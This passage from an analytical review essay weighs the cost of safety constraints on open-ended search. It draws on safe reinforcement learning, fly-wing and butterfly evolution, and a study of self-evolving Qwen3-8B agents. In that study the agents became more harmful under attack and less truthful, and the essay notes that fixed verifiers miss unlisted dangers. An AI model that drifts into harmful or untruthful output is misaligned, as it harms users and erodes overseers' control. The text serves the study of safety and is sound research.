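To prove an actual decline, the paper adds assumptions about training. The agents learn from $N$ samples of their own output, so a behaviour with probability $p$ is missing from the samples with probability $(1-p)^N$. For $p=0.1\%$, that is about 37% with 1,000 samples but only about 1 in 22,000 with 10,000. The paper also assumes that a behaviour tends to lose probability whenever it and everything similar are missing from the samples. A rare safe behaviour, such as refusing an unusual request, could gradually disappear this way. But the theorem begins at a stage where some important safe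 behaviour has already become that rare, so it describes how a loss continues without proving that one must start. The formal result is that isolated systems "typically" degrade, which is much weaker than the impossibility claimed in the abstract.

The experiment ran agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, through 20 rounds of self-improvement. In one version the agents trained on questions they set each other, and in the other they shared a growing memory. The researchers attacked the agents with 50 harmful requests and rated the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5. The self-trained agents' average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1. Truthfulness fell in both versions, and faster in the one with shared memory. Because the agents already gave fairly harmful answers under attack before they began to evolve, the experiment provides little evidence about what happens to a system that starts out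 safe.

Wang and colleagues also collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, an agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and other agents joined and wrote doctrine for it without objecting. These examples are weak evidence for the theorem, because the paper's abstract calls Moltbook open-ended and distinguishes it from the two closed systems.

One of their remedies, none of which they tested, is a verifier that removes unsafe output before the agents learn from it. The verifier could be a person or a fixed program with written rules. The program needs no human input once the search begins, so a system that contained one and could not change it would still be isolated by their definition. Their formal model allows for such a filter, since it lets the system select which outputs the agents learn from. Removing unsafe output raises the share of safe behaviour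 in the samples, but it cannot restore a rare safe behaviour that the agents have stopped producing. A fixed verifier also misses dangers its rules do not cover, as Wang and colleagues note, and an open-ended search will keep producing new ones.

Another remedy is to compare the agents regularly with the original model and roll them back if they have moved too far. This would stop some harmful drift. But an open-ended search is supposed to move away from its starting point, and the comparison would not show whether a change was harmful or useful. A tight limit would therefore reduce novelty to gain safety, as Sheth and colleagues would expect, and every rollback would also slow the search.

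*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* leaves open whether autonomy and safety must be traded. Some systems improve their safety with a teacher model that people fixed before the self-evolution loop began, but those systems don't generate all their own feedback. If an agent that does could preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle without human input, the trade would not be necessary.

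## What a search loses when it may not enter unsafe regions

Nobody has measured how much safety rules hinder an open-ended search, but researchers have measured something close to it in reinforcement learning. There a program called an agent learns by trial, observing its situation and acting to increase a number called the reward. If the agent controls a robot or a medical device, a bad trial can do damage. The field of safe exploration studies how an agent can learn while keeping harmful trials below a set limit, ideally zero. These agents are doing directed search, because they pursue one fixed reward and avoid harms defined in advance. That weakens the comparison with open-ended search, but it lets researchers train the same kind of agent with and without the limit and compare the scores.

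### Limits on average and limits at every step

Most of this work uses a model called the constrained Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the agent is in some state $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It then receives a reward $r$ and also a cost $c$, a second number that measures harm. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d.$$

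The agent maximises its expected total reward while its expected total cost stays at or below $d$. (Many versions also give less weight to later steps.)

This limit holds only on average. Say a robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends in a hazard, and $d$ is 25. A robot that spends 25 steps there in every run meets the limit, and so does one that stays out for nine runs and spends 250 steps there on the tenth. If a single step in the hazard wrecks the robot, the limit protects neither. A stricter rule keeps the cost below a threshold at every step, either with certainty or with a high stated probability. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) reviews the main formulations and how they relate mathematically.

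A measure of total violation can hide unsafe episodes by letting safer ones offset them. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) adds up how far each training episode goes over or under the budget and counts only a positive total. With a budget of 10, an episode that uses 16 and another that uses 4 add up to no violation. A stricter measure, which Liu, Li and Yang credit to earlier work, adds up only the overruns and gives 6.

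### How SafeOpt explores

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, designed an algorithm called SafeOpt for limits that hold at every step. One of their applications is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice may hurt the patient. Each possible choice $x$ has an unknown value $f(x)$, and a trial returns that value plus some noise. No trial may have a true value below a threshold $h$, so the same number measures both benefit and safety. SafeOpt works as follows:

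1. It starts from a safe seed, a set of choices that people already know to be safe.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model which assumes that similar choices have similar values. For every choice it gives a lower bound $\ell(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)$ that enclose the true value with high probability. The two bounds lie close together near past trials and far apart elsewhere.
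3. It certifies new choices as safe. SafeOpt assumes that $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so if $\ell(x)-L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\ge h$, then $x'$ must be safe too.
4. Among the certified choices, it marks those whose trial might let it certify more, and those that might turn out to be the best.
5. It tries whichever marked choice has the widest gap between its bounds, then goes back to step 2.

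The guarantee covers only the choices that this procedure can reach. If trials can reveal $f$ only to within an error $\varepsilon$, one round of certification enlarges a safe set $S$ to

$$R_\varepsilon(S)=S\cup\{x:\ \exists x'\in S,\ f(x')-\varepsilon-L\cdot\mathrm{dist}(x,x')\ge h\}.$$

Repeating this from the seed until nothing changes gives the safely reachable set. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every trial is safe and, after a finite number of trials, SafeOpt recommends a choice within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in that set. The theorem assumes that $L$ is correct and guarantees nothing about choices outside the set. Sui and colleagues write that we "cannot hope that any safe algorithm will be able to identify the global optimum". *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to several safety measures that are separate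 from the quantity to maximise, and its guarantee also covers only the safely reachable set.

### Two safe intervals and a gap

A small example shows what can lie beyond the boundary. Let the choice be a dial setting from 0 to 10, with a safety threshold of 0, exact measurements and $L=1$. These are the true values, which change in a straight line from one setting to the next:

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
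|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Every setting strictly between 4 and 6 is unsafe. The best setting in the near interval is 2, with a value of 2, and the best overall is 9, with a value of 3.

SafeOpt starts at its seed, setting 1, and measures a value of 1. The value cannot drop by more than 1 per unit, so every setting from 0 to 2 must be safe. A trial at 2 returns 2, which certifies settings up to 4. The value at 4 is 0, which leaves no margin to certify anything beyond it. SafeOpt recommends setting 2 and never tries 9. If it could measure values only to within 0.5, it would certify only 0.5 to 3.5.

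A narrower gap would not help. If the margin at one setting is large enough to certify another, it also certifies every setting between them, and when $L$ is right, none of those can be unsafe. On a single dial, SafeOpt can therefore cross a gap only by mistake. For example, if $L$ were wrongly set to 0.5, the trial at 2 would certify everything up to 6, including the unsafe setting 5. With a second dial there may be a safe way round, just as the robot in a maze can go round a forbidden dead end.

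The best value the search found, the usual measure of performance, was 2 instead of 3. SafeOpt also missed half of the safe settings, which matters more for a search meant to find many different things.

The loss disappears if an engineer already knows that setting 7 is safe and adds it to the seed. SafeOpt then certifies 6 to 8, then 6 to 10, and finds 9. The algorithm in *GoSafe* (2021), designed for robots, can also find safe settings outside the certified set. It tries uncertified settings and ends a trial early if the robot reaches the edge of the region it considers safe. A setting that passes becomes a new starting point for the search. This enlarges the safely reachable set, but the algorithm is still guaranteed to find the best overall setting only if that setting lies within the set. The method also works only if harm develops slowly enough for the algorithm to interrupt it.

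### Getting back to safety

SafeOpt can move directly from one certified setting to any other, but a vehicle has to pass through the states in between. In *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) therefore let the agent visit a state only if it can certify the state as safe, reach it from states already certified, and return to them by a safe route. Without the last condition, an agent can meet the safety threshold at every step and still end up in a state it cannot leave.

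Researchers tested their SafeMDP algorithm on a map of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. A simulated rover moved one metre at a time and could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees. One corner of the map contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

| Version | What happened |
|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds, with no unsafe move |
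| No preference for places that might extend the safe area | Safe, but explored only a small part in the same number of rounds |
| No requirement to be able to return | Soon got stuck with no safe path to its next target |
| No slope limit | Crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move |
| Random moves | Attempted an unsafe move after some exploration |

SafeMDP explored more than the versions without its restrictions, partly because each run ended at the first unsafe move. That is a reasonable rule for a rover that nobody can repair. If harm ends the search, a safety rule can increase what the search finds. But SafeMDP leaves the crater floor unexplored, whatever might be there. Its safety guarantee was also weaker than the theorem's, because Turchetta and colleagues used narrower confidence bounds than the theorem requires. Those bounds are meant to ensure safety in each round,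 not over the whole run.

### The reward that agents give up

Larger benchmarks measure a different loss. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe-learning methods with PPO, a standard method that ignores costs. Each method trains simulated robots on eight tasks, with ten runs of 500 million steps per task. Each task has three levels of difficulty and a cost limit of 25 per episode. Only the finished policy has to meet the limit, and only on average.

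The table gives the reward of the best method that stayed within the limit, as a share of PPO's reward on the same task. A dash means that PPO met the limit without being constrained to.

| Task | PPO's cost, easiest level | Reward kept, easiest level | Reward kept, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a goal among hazards | 227.7 | 100% | 82% |
| Walk on six legs with some feet off the ground | 59.5 | 99% | 1% |
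| Drive to targets among hazards | 100.4 | 94% | 218% |
| Drive in circles inside a boundary | 45.0 | 90% | 45% |
| Reach a target with an arm, avoiding hazards | 84.8 | 86% | 61% |
| Run under a speed limit | 1,153.0 | 45% | 35% |
| Walk under a low ceiling | 20.2 | – | 71% |
| Walk a path with hazard zones | 15.0 | – | 39% |

A search loses little when the agent can go round the danger. In the easiest version of the driving task, PPO drives straight through the hazards and reaches 33 targets in a sample episode, while one constrained method avoids most of the hazards and still reaches 31. The losses are large when the rewarded behaviour is itself unsafe. A runner is rewarded for moving forward, so a speed limit directly reduces its reward. In the hardest version of the circle task, the ideal circle lies outside the permitted boundary. At the hardest level, the six-legged robot has to keep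 four of its feet off the ground, and no method that met the limit learned to walk that way.

These percentages are rough. They use the best of several methods for each task, which favours the constrained methods, and PPO's reward is not the maximum possible. At the hardest level of the target task, one constrained method's reward was more than twice PPO's, so PPO must have found a poor solution there. Tuning also has a large effect. On the block-pushing task, changing one general training setting raised a constrained method's reward from 25 to 81, with its cost still just under 25. PPO's reward in the main comparison was 64.5.

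*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) summarises such results as the percentage of cost removed for each 1% of reward given up. On the easiest target task in *CRAX*, the best method that stayed within the cost limit removed about 12% of the cost for each 1% of reward. For running, the figure was 1.8%.

Reward falls faster as the safety limit tightens. When Tomilin and colleagues trained one method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than raising it to 35 increased it. On Safety Gymnasium, an older benchmark, *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports two methods that treat safety as survival at each step. Both had far fewer violations than unconstrained training and kept competitive rewards across eight tasks. On one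 task, though, a version of one method either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward.

None of this measures the kind of loss SafeOpt had on the dial, where it could not reach a permitted result. The agents in *CRAX* could enter hazards while they learned, so the benchmark measures the loss from requiring the final policy to be safe. Researchers have studied the loss from restricted exploration mostly through theorems.

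### The extra trials that safety needs

A safety rule can also make learning slower. For problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, Liu, Li and Yang prove bounds on how many episodes an agent needs before it can return a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best permitted one. If the policy may exceed the cost budget by $\varepsilon$, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, as many as an agent with no budget would need. If it may not exceed the budget at all, the figure is about

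$$\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where $\zeta$ is the difference between the budget and the expected cost of the safest possible policy. The ratio of the two figures is $H^2/\zeta^2$. With 100 steps per episode and a $\zeta$ of 20, strictness multiplies the number of episodes by 25. With a $\zeta$ of 2, it multiplies it by 2,500. (Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.)

The multiplier is large when even the safest policy nearly exhausts the budget, because the agent then has to estimate costs very precisely. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* (2022), a tiny error in the estimated cost can make the best policy seem to exceed the budget, and the agent may then settle for a much worse one. This result is a lower bound for a closely related problem, so no algorithm can avoid the multiplier there. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for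 Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a bound with the same factor of $1/\zeta^2$ for tasks that run indefinitely.

The results describe worst cases in problems small enough to list every state. "Zero violation" means that the expected cost of the agent's final policy stays within the budget, though episodes during training may still exceed it. The multiplier therefore applies to guaranteeing an average, and enforcing a limit on every trial could require a larger one.

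### Letting a simulator take the risk

If the harmful trials take place in a simulator, a search can avoid most of what it would lose by learning safely. One of the strongest methods in *CRAX* exceeded the safety limit by more than 100% on average while it learned to run, although the finished policy met the limit. On a physical robot, that might mean many falls, but in the simulator it did no damage. PPO also completed a full run of 500 million steps on the arm task in only 13 minutes. In the dial example, a simulator would let the search try setting 5 and go on to 9.

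A simulator cannot recover the reward that a safe policy has to give up, because a speed limit slows a runner however it learned to run. A simulator also helps only to the extent that it is accurate.

Learning freely first and adding the limit afterwards does not always work either. Tomilin and colleagues tried this at the hardest level, starting agents from an unconstrained policy and then training them under the limit. On the path with hazard zones, these agents earned more reward than those trained under the limit from the start, but on the arm task, all but one of the methods exceeded the limit. The agents were trained and tested only in the simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how much simulator training would reduce the risk on a physical robot. *CRAX* also didn't test model-based methods, in which the agent learns a model of the world and plans with it.

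Prior knowledge can partly replace a simulator. SafeMDP started with a model of how each move would change the rover's position and assumed that heights vary smoothly, so it only had to learn the heights. Turchetta and colleagues note that with weaker assumptions the agent has to be more careful and take more measurements.

### What carries over to open-ended search

SafeOpt needs a measure of distance under which nearby choices are about equally safe. Such a measure often exists for dial settings and terrain but usually not for programs, since changing one character in a file path can turn a script that clears a temporary folder into one that deletes a user's documents. If the Lipschitz constant $L$ has to be large enough to allow for such jumps, each trial can certify almost no other choices as safe.

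Where a suitable distance does exist, safe exploration and novelty search conflict. With exact measurements, SafeOpt can certify an artifact only if it lies within $(f(x')-h)/L$ of some tested artifact $x'$. A search that rewards distance from everything tested so far prefers the artifacts for which SafeOpt has the least information. On the dial, a search that always tried the setting farthest from past trials would go from 1 and 2 straight to 10. That setting happens to be safe and lies in the far interval, but the same rule leads to setting 5 within a few more trials. The certification rule limits how new each artifact can be, but not how far the search can travel in many small steps, provided a safe path exists. Sheth and colleagues' proposal to stay within a small distance of safe behaviour and Zhu and Van Roy's expanding limit on switches have the same effect.

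The loss can be larger than the set $L(F)$ from the pessimistic argument, the permitted artifacts that can be reached only through forbidden ones. If an alteration could take the dial directly from 3 to 7, there would be a safe path to the far interval and $L(F)$ would be empty. SafeOpt still would not take that path, because it cannot certify 7 beforehand. So a ban on known dangers removes $L(F)$, while a rule that every trial must be proven safe also removes whatever nobody can prove safe in time, which may include most artifacts unlike any before.

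The requirement that a search be able to return is easier to meet in software, where an archive stores every earlier artifact. A search that reaches a useless program can load an older one and continue from there. The requirement matters again once a trial has effects outside the computer that an archive can't undo, such as a sent message or a released organism.

Somebody also has to define the harm. In *CRAX* the simulator reports exactly how much each step counts against the safety limit, and the agents receive the positions of hazards from simulated sensors. When Tomilin and colleagues replaced those sensor readings with camera images, every method earned less reward and found it harder to stay within the limit. On five of the eight tasks no method, including PPO, learned anything useful from images. An open-ended search faces a harder version of this problem, because neither it nor its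 designers know in advance what the hazards look like. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* handles unwritten rules by learning from experts' behaviour. That could help while a search stays close to what experts do, but an open-ended search is supposed to go beyond that.

Some losses matter less when a search has no fixed reward. An open-ended search can use its trials on something else, whereas a runner with one goal cannot make up for a speed limit. But the lack of a reward also makes losses harder to notice. A search that never leaves the near interval may keep finding new settings there and appear to be working well.

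### Selective discovery

In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues proposed two selective-discovery benchmarks to measure how much a search loses by avoiding catastrophic artifacts with a given level of confidence. In the simpler one, novelty search may never try a movement that ends in a wall.

The other benchmark uses MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides behaviours into a grid of niches and keeps the best artifact found for each. It would build on a 2015 system by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that evolved images to fit the categories of an image classifier. The search may decide only which stored artifacts to breed from, and it fails if it finds a high-scoring artifact in a niche the designer has forbidden. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that the search could use how niches are related in meaning. For example, a search that must not produce a picture of a revolver might breed less often from pictures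 of power drills. That would probably slow the search for good pictures of drills, and the benchmark would measure by how much.

The robot version is stricter because a single crash is a failure, whereas the image version tolerates a poor picture of a revolver. This also makes it harder in one respect, since a search that has never crashed has no example of a crash to learn from. The search needs either a starting point known to be safe and an assumption that similar trials have similar results, as SafeOpt does, or a model of the walls, or a person who blocks dangerous trials. In both versions the designer lists everything forbidden at the start, so neither tests for unlisted harms.

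It is unclear whether anyone has built either benchmark. The related *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) uses MAP-Elites within model-based reinforcement learning under safety constraints, but its goal is to control a system safely, not to fill some niches while leaving others empty.

A first version of the test would take little work. Researchers could run novelty search in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze with one region forbidden, then compare the results with an unrestricted run. The unrestricted run would harm nobody because the maze is simulated. They would count the forbidden trials, the permitted places that only the unrestricted run reaches, and the extra trials the restricted run needs to reach the other permitted places. Results from a single maze would mostly depend on where the researchers had drawn the forbidden region, so the test would need many random mazes, like the 360 in Lehman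 and Stanley's second study, with the region placed at random in each.

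## Whether limits on variation help or hinder biological evolution

Researchers can run a maze search with and without a forbidden region, but the evolution of life, the longest open-ended search on record, happened only once and always under limits. One limit is the minimal criterion that an organism must survive and reproduce. Physics also rules out some bodies, and the way bodies grow makes some variants common and others rare or absent. Biologists disagree about whether such limits have held evolution back or helped it.

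### Limits from physics and limits from growth

A physical constraint follows from the laws of physics and applies to an organism however it develops. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section of its leg bones only fourfold, so each square centimetre of bone carries twice the load. This is why an elephant's legs are thicker for its size than a mouse's.

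John Maynard Smith and colleagues gave the standard definition of a developmental constraint in 1985: a bias in the variants that development produces, or a limit on their range, that results from the structure or dynamics of the developing system. Most mutations affect an adult's form by altering some step between egg and adult, and growth turns random mutations into an uneven assortment of forms. Adult centipedes, for instance, almost always have an odd number of pairs of legs, so a breeder who wanted an even number would have almost no variants to select.

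Selection acts later, by removing variants that already exist. In terms of the search loop, developmental constraints limit what the search generates, and selection limits what it can build on. Both leave gaps in the range of living forms, and it is hard to tell which of them caused a given gap. *Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* describes how the palaeontologist David Raup used a simple mathematical model of growth to work out which mollusc shells should be possible. Some of those shells don't occur in nature. They may work badly, they may not have evolved yet, or real molluscs may be unable to grow them.

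### Closing off forms or channelling variation

On one reading, constraints hinder evolution because development cannot produce some useful bodies, so selection cannot favour them. This is close to the pessimist's complaint about safety filters.

The other reading is that development channels variation toward forms that work. Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart, who call their version of this idea facilitated variation, argue that animals share a set of core processes that have hardly changed for hundreds of millions of years, and that these processes adjust to one another. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, muscles and nerves grow to fit it, and blood vessels grow toward whatever tissue is short of oxygen. A single mutation can therefore produce a longer leg that works. If bone, muscle, nerve and vessel each needed a separate mutation with a one-in-a-thousand chance, all four would occur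 together once in a trillion births. But the core processes can barely change, because most mutations that disturb them are fatal.

Andreas Wagner's work on neutral networks explains how a population can keep a working form and still reach new ones. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype (observable form or function) and are connected by single mutations. A gene 300 letters long has 900 neighbours, the variants that differ from it by one letter, because each letter can change to any of three others. Some neighbours do the same job as the original, so a population can drift from one to the next without losing the function. After many such steps, the gene has a different set of 900 neighbours, and some of these may do something useful that none of the old ones did. This only works if the network is large and connected, because a population can't drift without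 losing the function if all 900 neighbours are broken.

Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, cite evolution as an existence proof that recombining reusable parts under constraints can keep producing novelty. Evolution does prove that limits and long-running novelty are compatible, but it doesn't show what would have evolved under fewer limits. Better evidence on that question comes from experiments in which people push a species in a direction its development seems to resist.

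### Breeding butterflies against the grain

The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has eyespots along the edges of its wings, each with a white centre, a black disc and a gold outer ring. The eyespots vary together, so a butterfly with one large eyespot tends to have other large ones, and a butterfly with one unusually gold eyespot tends to have others that are unusually gold. This pattern looks like a developmental constraint, and researchers tried to break it in two experiments.

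Beldade, Koops and Brakefield (2002), in *Developmental constraints versus flexibility in morphological evolution*, selected on the size of two forewing eyespots. Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008), in *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, selected on the colour of two hindwing eyespots (the share of black to gold) and compared the results with those for size. Both experiments drew on the same laboratory stock, starting with 2,254 females for size and 1,056 for colour. The researchers selected some lines to change both eyespots in the same way, for example toward larger, and others to change them in opposite ways, with two lines for each direction of selection. In each generation they measured roughly 200 females per line and bred from the most extreme 35 to 40, with males chosen at random. After ten generations they calculated how far each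 line had moved per unit of selection. The table averages those rates over both eyespots and all lines.

| Trait | Correlation between the eyespots at the start | Rate when pushed the same way | Rate when pushed opposite ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Colour | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Selection changed eyespot size about as easily in one direction as in another. Within ten generations, it produced butterflies with one large and one small forewing eyespot, in combinations not seen in the starting population. Selection shifted colour by two to three standard deviations when it favoured gold in both eyespots or black in both, but selection for one gold and one black eyespot produced no new combinations.

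Correlations in the starting population did not predict this difference. Its eyespots were, if anything, less tightly correlated in colour than in size, and the genetic correlations were similar (0.68 for colour and 0.58 for size, with overlapping margins of error). Allen and colleagues think the difference lies in how the eyespots grow. Each eyespot has its own centre, which releases a chemical signal whose strength sets the eyespot's size. Colour depends on how strongly the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and that response seems to be set for the whole wing. They tested this by piercing young wings at a spot where no eyespot normally forms, which makes one appear. The extra eyespot was golder in the gold lines than in the black lines, although nobody had selected on that part of the wing.

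Related species show the same pattern, with eyespots on the same wing often differing in size but hardly ever in colour. This is consistent with a limit that lasted as many species diverged, though similar selection in all of them could have had the same effect. Allen and colleagues also admit that chance could have played a part, since the stock may have contained rare variants for size and none for colour.

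*Why call it developmental bias when it is just development?* disputes the usual view that the size experiment shows no developmental constraint. Eyespots can change size only because development can make them in different sizes independently, so development explains the success with size as much as the failure with colour. This seems right, and it makes the two readings seem more compatible. The eyespots' separate signalling centres help size vary, while the wing's shared response hinders variation in colour.

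### Forty million years of fly wings

Ten generations is a short time, and a barrier that stops a breeder might give way over millions of years. Fly wings offer a test. Houle, Bolstad and colleagues (2017), in *Mutation predicts 40 million years of fly wing evolution*, measured more than 50,000 wings, marking 12 points on each where veins meet. From laboratory lines they estimated how much variation new mutations add to each aspect of wing shape, and from 112 species of fruit fly and their relatives they estimated how fast each aspect had diverged. If $M$ is the mutational variance in some direction of shape and $R$ is the rate of divergence in the same direction, the relationship they fitted is

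$$\log R = a + b\log M.$$

They found $b=1.02$, so directions in which mutation produces ten times as much variation had diverged about ten times as fast. One would expect this if the supply of mutations limited evolution.

The wings evolved too slowly to fit that explanation. Without selection, random drift should add variance among species at a rate of $2V_M$ per generation, where $V_M$ is the variance that mutation adds to a trait in each generation. The wings diverged at less than a ten-thousandth of that rate. Mutation generates as much variance in 187 generations as the species accumulated in a million years (roughly ten million generations). Breeders have shifted wing shape by several standard deviations in a few dozen generations. So the flies had plenty of variation, and something else limited their divergence.

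Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Fly wing evolution explained by a neutral model with mutational pleiotropy*, replied that the proportionality was an artifact of how Houle and colleagues had compared $M$ and $R$. Houle's team had chosen directions of shape from the average of the two, which favours directions they share. In simulations, this method gave a slope near 1 whatever the true slope was. When Jiang and Zhang took the directions from $M$ alone, the slope fell to 0.54, so ten times the mutational variation goes with only about three and a half times the divergence.

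Later studies still find an alignment, though a weaker one. In *Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (2023) and *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings* (2025), Rohner and Berger used a different measure of what development tends to produce, the difference between the left and right wings of the same fly. The two wings share genes and environment, so any difference between them is an accident of growth. The 2025 study covers more than 900 species and 185 million years. It takes its directions of shape from a separate species, which guards against the bias that Jiang and Zhang found. The slope is 0.66 against mutational variation and 0.61 against left-right differences.

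### Why the wings changed so slowly

Jiang and Zhang's explanation is pleiotropy, the tendency of one mutation to affect several traits. In their model, wing shape doesn't affect the fly's fitness, but most mutations that alter it also alter something that does, so selection removes those mutations. Traits with more mutational variation probably involve more genes, so mutations affecting them have more side effects, which would explain a slope below 1.

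The evidence on whether wing shape affects survival and reproduction is mixed. Rohner and Berger (2025) measured wing shape, lifespan, growth, survival and early reproduction in 71 lines of the fly *Sepsis punctum*. They found no link between wing shape and the other traits, though they note that their experiment could have missed a subtle one. Brändén and De Lisle (2026) ran a larger test in *Apparent stabilizing selection explains micro- and macroevolution of Drosophila wings*. They put each fruit fly in a vial with a mate and a rival of its own sex, then used eye colour to tell whose offspring were whose. Among 1,806 flies, those with wings further from the average shape left fewer offspring, and the effect was about ten times stronger in males. Rohner and Berger did not measure how males fare against rivals.

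Brändén and De Lisle think wing shape is probably not what selection acts on. Their flies had lived in the laboratory for over 500 generations and had little need to fly well. Twenty-nine flies that lacked a cross-vein, a much bigger defect than an odd shape, did no worse than the others, though that is a small sample. The selection they measured is strong enough to explain the slow divergence only if the long-run breeding population was small, about 140 flies by their best estimate and at most roughly 5,000. But some estimates for fruit flies exceed a million.

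Cai (2026), in *Persistent selection on size explains micro- and macroevolutionary alignments in fly wings*, asks how little selection could account for the slow evolution of fly wings. In simulations using the measured mutational variation, selection on wing size alone made all 24 shape traits diverge about a hundred times more slowly than under weak selection or none. The slowdown in real wings is more than ten-thousandfold, so selection on size is at best part of the explanation. Relative to what mutation supplies, size in real flies also has only about a fifth as much genetic variation as the typical shape trait, as one would expect if selection kept removing it.

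Rohner and Berger instead prefer the explanation that selection for wings whose shape suits their size has influenced both how species diverged and development. These researchers disagree about which traits selection acts on, but they all agree that too few mutations is not the explanation.

The wing case began as a study of limits on variation, but it is mostly about a filter, which makes it relevant to search constraints. If Cai or Jiang and Zhang are right, a filter on one property can slow change in dozens of others connected to it only by shared genes. A safety rule that rejects programs for one feature could likewise slow the development of every ability that tends to arise with that feature. However, nobody knows whether the flies lost anything as a result. Their wings have worked for 40 million years, and a better wing may or may not have been able to evolve.

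### Foxes, bees and toads

The limits discussed so far arose inside living things, but people have also tried to steer living systems from outside. Ecoffet and colleagues take two such attempts, a fox breeding experiment and a toad release, as evidence about open-ended search. Dmitry Belyaev began the fox experiment in Siberia in 1959. He selected foxes by how they reacted to people, much as earlier breeders had done in turning wolves into dogs.

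Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that the products of an open-ended process can respond very well to shaping afterwards. Belyaev's fox experiment provides little evidence about limits on the process itself, because ranking foxes by tameness was a directed search that started from an animal evolution had already produced. If the experiment carries over to AI, it supports letting the search run and then adapting what comes out. But the breeders could see whether a fox was tame by approaching its cage, while a dangerous program may show no sign of danger until somebody uses it.

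The foxes also acquired traits that nobody had selected for, such as floppy ears and spotted coats. It is uncertain how much of this came from the selection, because the founding animals came from fur farms that had already bred foxes for unusual coats. Any of these traits that did come from the selection are another case like the eyespots, in which selecting for one trait also changes others.

The failures that Ecoffet and colleagues cite happened after species escaped or were released into new places. Killer bees came from an attempt to increase honey production. Researchers had imported African bees to Brazil, and in 1957 some escaped from an apiary and bred with the local ones. Growers in Australia wanted cane toads to eat the beetles in sugar cane, but the toads poisoned many of the native animals that ate them. The toads went on evolving, and those at the edge of their range now have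 longer legs and spread faster than the first arrivals did. Neither case involved a limit on variation. They bear on the plan to search freely behind a boundary, since the bees got through a boundary and the toads changed after release. Failures like these are also more memorable than successes, such as the moth that Australia imported in the 1920s to control its prickly pear cactus.

### How far the analogy goes

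These limits did not arise for safety, and under them evolution produced venom, malaria and smallpox as readily as wings. If Kirschner and Gerhart are right, facilitated variation favours viable organisms, whether or not they harm others. It is therefore evidence for filters that test whether an artifact works, but not for bans on dangerous artifacts.

The limits also evolve. Houle and colleagues raise the possibility that the pattern of mutation is a result of long-term evolution rather than its cause, and Rohner and Berger lean toward something similar, though theorists disagree about how easily selection can reshape development. If past selection did shape development to produce useful variation, the benefit came from that selection, which a designer's initial rule has not gone through. A designer can revise the rule later, but a search that has adapted to it for thousands of generations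 may keep those adaptations even after the rule is lifted. *Perfect mimicry between Heliconius butterflies is constrained by genetics and development* mentions a similar case in malaria, where one mutation makes the parasite resistant to a drug and also favours further mutations that depend on it, so the parasite does not simply return to its old form when doctors stop using the drug.

A single evolutionary history cannot show what limits on variation prevented. Every organism anyone has studied is one that the limits allowed, so the record is bound to make the limits look harmless. Stephen Jay Gould doubted that human-like intelligence would appear again if one could replay the tape of life. Ecoffet and colleagues describe the evidence on this question from isolated continents and laboratory evolution as nuanced, with no straightforward conclusion.

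The butterfly experiments suggest that a rule sacrifices less when the forbidden feature can be separated from the wanted ones. Correlations among existing artifacts are a poor guide to whether it can, as they were for the eyespots, whose sizes Beldade and colleagues separated through selection. Before banning programs that copy themselves, a team could spend a few hundred generations, in a sealed simulation, selecting for programs that do useful work without copying themselves. If the programs can still do the work, the ban would probably sacrifice little. If selection can't separate the two, the ban would sacrifice much more, though the team may still want it.

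Open-ended search on a computer can also be replayed, unlike biological evolution. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a fixed time, then forking it into independent copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge from their shared past. To test a rule's effect, a team could impose it on half of the copies. It would need many copies with and without the rule, because even unrestricted copies will drift apart by chance.

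## Whether search in closed formal domains can still surprise

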